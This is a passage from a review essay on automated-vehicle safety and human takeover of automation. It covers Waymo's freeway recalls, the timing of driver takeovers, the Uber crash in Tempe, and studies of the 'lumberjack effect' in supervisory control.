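Higher speeds make all of this worse. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 114 metres to stop from 105 km/h. A driver at freeway speed therefore has to notice a stationary car from about four times as far away.

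Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which the company's cars had trouble with roadworks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and on 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

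One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, expected his Waymo to pull over when it reached the roadworks. He told CBS News (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*) that it sped up to about 70 mph in the closed lane and kept going for roughly 20 seconds. At that speed it would have covered more than 600 metres.

These cars failed to slow down or stay out, which is a different fault from stopping in the wrong place, but the danger of stopping helps to explain it. A car that halts for every doubtful cone may cause a crash behind it, but if it carries on, it may reach the people the cones are protecting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar defect in Waymo's cars, which might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

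Waymo paused freeway trips, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The problem came back in the autumn. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get past police who were weaving slowly across the lanes of Interstate 280 to hold back traffic.

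California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, The Straits Times reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", although the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the first still had no permanent remedy. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick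 Fixes*, written after the June recall, had already asked why it was so hard to get such fixes to work, and the November recalls strengthen that question.

### What better design can fix

Boeing's redesign of MCAS includes three safeguards often proposed in response to these objections. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per high reading instead of repeatedly, and it can no longer push the nose down too far for a pilot to correct by pulling on the column.

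Comparing sensors protects against the failure of a single one. With only two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it can only switch the system off. This is acceptable for MCAS because the pilots can fly without it. A driverless car can't switch off its steering at 100 km/h, so it needs a third source of information or a second complete system.

Extra copies don't help if they all make the same mistake. Kröger and Brettin draw on the nuclear industry's experience that very high reliability takes both more backups and backups of different designs, such as different makes of emergency diesel generator. CNN reports that two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move, as a third presumably would have. The seven cars that drove between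 the cones on one day in May appear to have failed in a similar way.

Limiting the machine's authority reduces the harm when it acts on a false reading. The F-16 system takes control only for the few seconds of the escape, and a reactor that shuts down needlessly costs its owner money but seldom endangers anyone. Limiting how hard a car can brake on its own reduces the harm when it reacts to a shadow, but it also means the car slows less before a real crash.

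An override can help when the sensors and the limits have both failed, provided someone on board has the time and strength to use it. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting off the trim. Slade had no such help, and no one answered until his car had pulled over. California now lets emergency officials order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should help with cars that block an ambulance, but it is too slow for a car speeding through roadworks. At 70 mph, the car would travel almost 4 kilometres in two minutes.

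Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should stay off roads where it has no acceptable way to stop, even if it can drive on them well while nothing goes wrong. California's bar has much the same effect, and Waymo is also keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy for the closed-lane defect. Waymo loses less by avoiding freeways than it might seem, because its best evidence of safety comes from other roads. TecnoAndroid cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the comparison Waymo described to California regulators in January covered surface streets. Restricting where cars drive doesn't help with trouble inside the permitted area, though. Both the railway tracks in San Diego and the intersections that Waymos blocked during the power outage were on city streets.

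## How long people need to take over, and how well they do it

A driver in the seat could move a car that has stopped on railway tracks or steer around roadworks that its software has misread. Whether they succeed depends on how long they need before they can act, how much time the car can give them, and how well they then drive.

### From the signal to the first movement

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look up, free their hands, work out what is happening, decide what to do, do it and then steady the car. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) collects typical times for the early steps. Drivers look at the road in less than a second, have a foot on the brake after about 1.5 seconds and touch the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Most of the averages cited for the whole takeover are between 2.1 and 4.1 seconds.

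Drivers put their hands on the wheel early because the movement is close to a reflex and the wheel is always in the same place. Assessing the traffic takes longer because it is different every time. A driver may have to find out which lane is blocked, whether the next one is free and how fast the cars behind are approaching.

In the model that Zeeb and colleagues propose, the driver moves and thinks at the same time, so the slower of the two processes sets the pace. Roughly,

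*T*<sub>takeover</sub> ≈ max(*T*<sub>hands</sub>, *T*<sub>decision</sub>)

If a driver's hands are ready after 1.8 seconds and the decision takes 2.9 seconds, getting the hands ready sooner won't help. But a driver who needs 4 seconds to put away a laptop will start late even if they decide quickly.

Zeeb and colleagues tested the model on 89 drivers in a simulator, who worked on a visual task while the car drove. The drivers took over twice with 12 seconds' warning, then faced an emergency. The vehicle ahead swerved at the last moment to reveal a broken-down one, and traffic filled the next lane, so the driver had to brake. Drivers whose earlier gaze behaviour put them in a high-risk group reacted late and more often inappropriately. They got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver is ready.

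Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way. A driver who swerves in the wrong direction after 1.5 seconds therefore still counts as taking over quickly.

### What speeds people up and slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, covering 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with averages for single conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between these condition averages, so individual drivers vary more than that.

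The shortest and longest average takeover times reflect what the experimenters asked for. In one study, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In another, they took almost 20 seconds to take over after a request that started a 60-second countdown, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to separate the causes. The average differences are below, with an asterisk marking those based on five studies or fewer.

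| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
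| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |

The effect of handheld devices fits the model above, because they occupy the hands as well as the mind. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthened takeovers, and that tasks that also occupy the hands lengthened them more. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance* adds that activities that block the driver's view of the road also delay takeovers. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

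A visual signal alone is a poor takeover request because someone looking at a film may miss it. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and vibration works even if they are listening to something. Refining the alert further seems to gain little. Signals that show where the danger is did not shorten average takeover times, although they might still help drivers respond well. The evidence on where drivers should feel a vibration is still fragmented, according to *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies. Zhang and colleagues think engineers would do better to prepare and train drivers than to invent new alerts.

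The benefit of experience supports that advice, but it also suggests that the 2.72-second average is too low. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. On the road, a driver may have gone months without a takeover request. Some experiments also left out people who never responded, which lowers the averages further.

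Age had no clear effect, even between people in their twenties and people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but be more willing to take over promptly when they don't strictly have to.

### Why more time makes people slower

Researchers recommend giving drivers more time, even though it makes them take over later. Drivers use the extra time to check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and look at the traffic before they touch the controls. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on manual driving between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to.

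What matters for safety is the time left after the driver starts to act:

time left = time budget − takeover time

Each extra second of time budget adds only about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time, which leaves the driver another 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to brake or change lanes, according to earlier meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint's 2026 review of 100 articles, reports figures from a 2024 experiment by Wu and others that shows this pattern over a wide range of time budgets at 60 km/h.

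| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), an early experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, set the pattern for this research. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, at a simulated 120 km/h, told them the automation was flawless, and gave them a demanding visual task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in their lane. Half the drivers got a takeover request 5 seconds before they would have hit it, and the other half got one 7 seconds before. They could brake or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group met the same accident while driving manually, without any alarm.

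With 5 seconds to take over, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. Liang and colleagues list the overall takeover times as 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, so drivers with the longer warning took about 0.8 seconds longer to act but still had 1.2 seconds more left afterwards. At 120 km/h, drivers had about 97 metres of road left after the 5-second warning and 137 metres after the 7-second one. Stopping within those distances would require braking at about 5.7 and 4.1 m/s², roughly the difference between hard and firm braking.

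The drivers with 5 seconds also braked more often and looked in their mirrors less. Two of them swerved onto the hard shoulder, and Gold and colleagues mention unnecessary full stops. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

The evidence that 7 seconds was better than 5 is weaker than later citations suggest. Drivers' accelerations, which indicate how violent the manoeuvre was, averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.7 m/s² with 7, but the difference was not statistically significant with 13 to 15 people per group. Both groups drove much more roughly than the manual drivers, who averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² in the two versions of the scenario. There were only 13 manual drivers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that two more seconds did not make up for having been out of the loop.

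Takeover quality is also harder to measure than takeover time. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature and no agreed standard. Some can be misleading. For instance, a driver who brakes as hard as possible will score well on distance from the obstacle, even if a car following closely could hit them from behind.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality follows an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse. A driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is still a hypothesis, and the expected decline is mostly in efficiency and comfort. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

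### Planning for slow drivers

If a car's time budget equalled the average takeover time, many drivers would not have started to act when it ran out. Adding a second or two may not be enough, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so situations that slow the typical driver tend to slow some drivers much more.

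In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took over in 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, half of them would start within 4.0 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.3. In 1,000 such takeovers, about 83 drivers would not start within a 7-second time budget, and about 12 would not start within a 10-second one.

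These figures are illustrative, since the situation was not urgent and some drivers would have hurried if it had been. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over. On the other hand, the volunteers were alert, and a curve fitted to their results can't predict how many real drivers will be asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget or estimate crash risk.

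Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use seven seconds, although several studies suggest this is too short for distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the recommended budgets and found that an average of 6.0 seconds remained, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By these figures, most of the recommended time is for what happens after the driver begins to act.

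One proposal is for cars to set the time budget for each driver and situation by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. A driver who is watching the road might get 8 seconds, and one absorbed in a film 12. This would suit a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit. It would help less with a sudden hazard, because the car can't give 12 seconds' notice of something it detects 5 seconds away.

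### How far ahead the car has to see

For a stationary hazard, the longest possible time budget is the distance at which the car recognizes the hazard divided by the car's speed. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres per second, or 361 metres in the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 gives a driver. The 100- and 250-metre distances in this table are illustrative.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Time to a hazard 100 m away | Time to a hazard 250 m away |
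| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 6.0 s | 15.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 3.6 s | 9.0 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 2.8 s | 6.9 s |

A car that recognizes a hazard at 250 metres can give 10 seconds' warning only at speeds up to 90 km/h. Better sensors would give more warning, and so would radio messages from vehicles further ahead, which Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The car can also gain time by slowing down as soon as it issues the request. If it brakes at *a* metres per second squared from speed *v*, the time *t* until it reaches a hazard *d* metres away satisfies

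*d* = *v* × *t* − ½ × *a* × *t*²

In the tightest condition of the emergency staged by Zeeb and colleagues, the obstacle was about 133 metres ahead, or 4.0 seconds away at 120 km/h. The car braked gently, at 2.5 m/s², which extended the time to 4.9 seconds. At 130 km/h, the same braking would extend the time to reach a hazard 250 metres ahead from 6.9 seconds to 11.5, but for a hazard 100 metres ahead, only from 2.8 to 3.1. Slowing down therefore adds a lot of time when the car detects the hazard early, though at some risk from the traffic behind. When the car detects it late, braking adds very little time, and the car has to handle the emergency itself.

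### The last six seconds in Tempe

Detecting an object is only the first step in recognizing a hazard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, while an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and intervening if necessary. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

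| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 s | The system detected the pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. It never predicted her path correctly. |
| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent. It did not make an emergency stop. |
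| About 1 s | The operator looked up. |
| About 0.2 s | The system sounded a warning to the operator. |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer left. |
| 0 s | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

The car detected the pedestrian from a little over 100 metres away. If it had alerted the operator then, and she had needed the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found on average, she would have had more than 50 metres left to stop. Hard braking from that speed takes less than 30. But the system did not alert her then, because it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path until the car was about 21 metres away. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

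Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the design relied on the operator. Uber's system was designed to warn her rather than brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe, but the warning came only about 0.2 seconds before impact. TechRadar's *Here's what the initial report into the fatal Uber self-driving car crash reveals* says that Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. A car that started braking at 7 m/s² one second before impact would have hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h instead of 63.

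The operator began steering about a second after she looked up, which is faster than most of the averages in Zhang and colleagues' collection but was too late to avoid the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, and it named her distraction by the phone as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for doing little to prevent operators from becoming complacent or to check whether they were watching. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

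Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have made a takeover unnecessary. The crash provides limited evidence about takeover requests because the only warning came too late for anyone to act on. It shows that a sensor can detect something far away and still leave little warning time if the software doesn't correctly interpret what was detected.

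### From simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage emergencies safely, but they can distort takeover times. The times can be too long because participants know they can't be hurt and may not hurry, or too short because participants have come to a laboratory to test automated driving and expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are better for finding out what affects takeover time than for measuring it exactly.

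Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. This is less than half of the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' collection. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so we can infer little from the comparison about how quickly a private driver who has been reading would take over.

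Newer experiments still rely heavily on simulation. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), for example, tested warnings given 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds before roadworks in a simulator built around a real vehicle.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from ordinary roads. It draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems and analyses 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. Most of these drivers intervened because they had seen something they didn't like, not in response to a request. The recordings therefore show what happened to the car after the takeover, but can't show how long drivers took to respond to a signal.

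The main measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was approaching the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of cases took more than five seconds.

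Time to collision can fall at first even when a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash, so the 78.5% figure does not show that drivers mishandled that share of takeovers. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the car ahead holds its speed, braking at 1.25 m/s² is just enough to avoid a crash. But because the gap is still shrinking, the time to collision starts to rise immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will avoid the crash comfortably, but the time to collision will fall before it rises.

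Some of the takeovers were clearly dangerous, though. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and classified 323 as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and many had probably chosen when to intervene. A Level 3 driver looking up from a film would be less aware of the road and unable to choose when to take over.

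The sample has its own bias, because the recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and many came from its users, who are probably more interested in the technology than most drivers. Still, because the study found that danger often peaks after the driver has taken over, Wang and Zhou want safety assessments to cover those seconds too, including whether the car should add to the driver's braking when it is too weak.

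## What automation does to workload, awareness and recovery from failure

A driver who takes over in two seconds still has to understand the traffic and steer well. Many researchers believe that as a machine does more of the work, ordinary operation gets easier and better, but people get worse at recovering when the machine fails. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who helped devise the four-stage model of automation, calls this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

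If the effect is real, no degree of automation is best at everything, and designers have to decide how much worse recovery from failure can be in exchange for better routine performance. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of students, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to professionals.

### A robot arm on the wrong path

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm. Operators had to move a load to a target without hitting a table or getting too close to a hazard, and could judge the load's position only from three camera views. They steered by hand, steered by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, or watched an autopilot follow the line.

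Everything worked perfectly through several hours of practice and six trials. In those trials, operators were faster and more accurate with the line than without it, and better still with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table and the autopilot followed it. The proximity warning also failed. Operators did worst with the autopilot on this trial, while with the line alone they did only slightly worse than when steering by hand.

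Wickens thinks people who have seen automation work many times stop checking it, and so notice faults late. They also understand the situation less well, because people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions they only watched (the generation effect). Over time, they may also lose their manual skill. He expects the first failure to be the worst, because it comes as a complete surprise. Experiments that stage several failures in one session may therefore make recovery look easier than it is.

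### Ranking 18 experiments

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them tested the lumberjack effect using 18 experiments. The experiments measured different things, such as how quickly people found a fault or how accurately they made decisions, and few reported effect sizes, so the 2014 team used ranks.

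Within each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting with manual work. They then ranked them by how well people had performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

To compare the two orders, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which covers every possible pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. If there are no ties,

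τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

An experiment with four conditions has six pairs to compare. If scores rise with automation in five pairs and fall in one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means scores rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means they fell with every increase.

The table gives the averages across experiments. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task by hand after the automation has broken down.

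| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | Reported *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is strong evidence. The team used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give *p*-values of about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because the published test statistic (*t* = −1.284 for 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided *p* of about 0.11, not 0.056.

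Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If there had been no ties, an average of 0.509 would mean that more automation went with better routine performance in about 75% of pairs and worse performance in the other 25%. It doesn't mean that automation improved performance by 51%. Each experiment also counts equally in the average, however few people took part.

The individual results vary widely. In five of the nine experiments that measured recovery, it got worse with more automation. In the box-clearing task that Endsley and Kaber gave their students, both workload and awareness tended to rise with automation, whereas the theory predicts that both fall.

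The 2014 team also suggested that the danger begins when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The team concluded that people who may have to recover from a failure should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

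The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey worked on both. The robot-arm experiment fits the proposed boundary, since the line only gave operators information, while the autopilot also acted on that information.

### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation. But only one of them measured return-to-manual performance, so there was very little evidence about professionals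 on this measure, which matters most in an emergency.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews ran test procedures on the pressure-relief system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant's behaviour. The crews worked either manually or with a computerized procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. They had to handle one failure, a valve that did not close.

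In the experiment, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives more detail on this 2002 experiment and three related ones. The awareness result was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). The operators' own ratings showed a clearer effect in the opposite direction. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble from being out of the loop.

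In a second experiment from 2002, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but again had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures, so this is weak evidence about licensed crews. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts flagged 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, but after further analysis Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

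Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications from records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. Several airlines also wrote policies that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale.

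### The objection that nothing automatic failed

Wickens and colleagues' most important reply is that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because the procedure system never failed. When the valve failed, the crews still had a working system to help them, and more help from it could easily improve their response. A proper test would have switched the system off or made it recommend a wrong step.

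This objection is right about the definition, but the experiment is still useful. Many emergencies begin with a plant fault while the automation is still working, and a designer would want to know that automating procedures doesn't make crews worse at handling these emergencies.

Wickens and colleagues also object to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators marked which plant parameters had been important, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A more direct method, which Endsley and Kaber used, is to freeze the simulation and question people about its current state.

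Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine operation with failures, and that it had only eight crews in each condition. With eight crews, a simple paired comparison needs a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They add that the operators' own ratings, which support the effect, deserved more weight.

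Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They see no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspect that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. They also defend their awareness questionnaire, which had detected differences between scenarios, and note that similar experiments at the same simulator had found the effects they tested for.

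In 2024 they argued for a broader definition of automation failure that includes automation that works as designed but receives false information, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The broader definition makes sense, but it still doesn't cover the valve experiment, in which the procedure system neither received false information nor gave bad advice.

Accident records suggest that professionals can lose awareness when they work with automation. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron documented in 2019, 58%, or about 15, involved poor awareness or a crew that was out of the loop. But the list leaves out flights on which crews recovered, so it can't show whether more automation makes recovery less likely. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that the laboratory results tell us little about experts, but they didn't show that experts recover as well when highly automated support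 fails as when less automated support does.

### When the simpler aid is the one that fails

An experiment published in 2025 complicates the idea that automating information is safer than automating action. In it, 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task with one or both of two aids. The simpler aid highlighted aircraft that were on course to pass too close together and left the person to separate them. The more advanced aid resolved the conflicts itself. The automation failed only once, which is more realistic than repeated failures.

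When their aid failed, people who had only the highlighting missed the failure 42 percentage points more often than people who had only the advanced aid. The highlighting group had apparently come to rely on it to tell them where to look, so they overlooked aircraft that it did not mark. A simple reading of the lumberjack effect would predict more misses with the advanced aid.

When the highlighting kept working, people with both aids noticed the advanced aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the advanced aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both aids failed together, their miss rate was 15 points higher. A second aid is therefore a useful check only if it can keep working when the first one fails, as with a backup computer in a driverless car.

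Wickens proposes making automation more transparent by showing people what it is doing and what information it is using. He describes experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A computer recommended manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and after a run of good advice it recommended one that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. These participants coped much better with the first bad recommendation and did slightly better when the advice was good.

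The display supplied information that an ordinary radar screen shows poorly, so part of the benefit may come from better data rather than from understanding the automation. This hardly matters to a designer, since the display improved recovery without making routine work worse.

### Workload and attention in partly automated cars

The most common supervisory job today is probably driving a Level 2 car. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. Workload was 0.04 standard deviations higher in manual driving, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so any average difference is probably small.

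However, different measures of workload gave different results. Reaction tests, in which drivers press a button when they notice a light, sound or vibration, suggested slightly more workload with automation. These tests are hard to interpret because both overload and boredom can slow a driver's responses. Drivers' own ratings suggested less workload with automation, but the difference was not significant. Ratings were clearly lower with automation, by 0.58 standard deviations, only in studies where drivers also had a second task. Automation seems to reduce drivers' workload mainly when they have another task to do.

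The effect of automation on workload also depends on whether drivers choose to use it. In a 2023 study by Cooper and others, workload differed between the modes when the experimenters told drivers which one to use, but not when drivers decided for themselves.

The effect on where drivers looked was larger. With the automation on, they looked away from the road and other relevant areas about half a standard deviation more. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in this result, and suggest that drivers with too little to do look for something to occupy them. Glances at the instrument panel increased most, and some of those may have been to check the automation.

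There is weaker evidence that drivers also take up other activities, such as using a phone. The increase was large in simulators, at 0.76 standard deviations, but that figure came from only three groups of participants. On real roads, the increase was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. An experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the studies, which may have discouraged drivers from picking up their phones.

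These results don't fit the lumberjack effect neatly, because drivers paid less attention to the road without a general reduction in workload. Vasta and Biondi did not examine how well the drivers would recover from a failure.

### A lunar arm and a vibrating vest

Two studies from October 2026 show how much supervisory control can help when the automation works. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 16 people collect rocks with a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. In one mode, they steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they selected a rock by looking at it and pressing a button, the arm picked it up, and they selected where to put it in the same way.

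In the experiment by He and colleagues, supervision cut the average time per rock from 47.7 seconds with the joystick to 18.4 seconds, and the workload score from 32.5 to 18.3 out of 100. In McCandlish's experiment sixty years earlier, supervision had reduced effort but not time. He and colleagues may slightly overstate the time saved, because they started timing supervised trials only once the arm had reached its waiting position, but joystick trials at the first movement.

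In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts, such as a warning of low oxygen. When the rocks could go anywhere on a platform, these alerts slowed joystick work by 20% and supervised work by 7%. Participants responded to the alerts about equally well in both modes.

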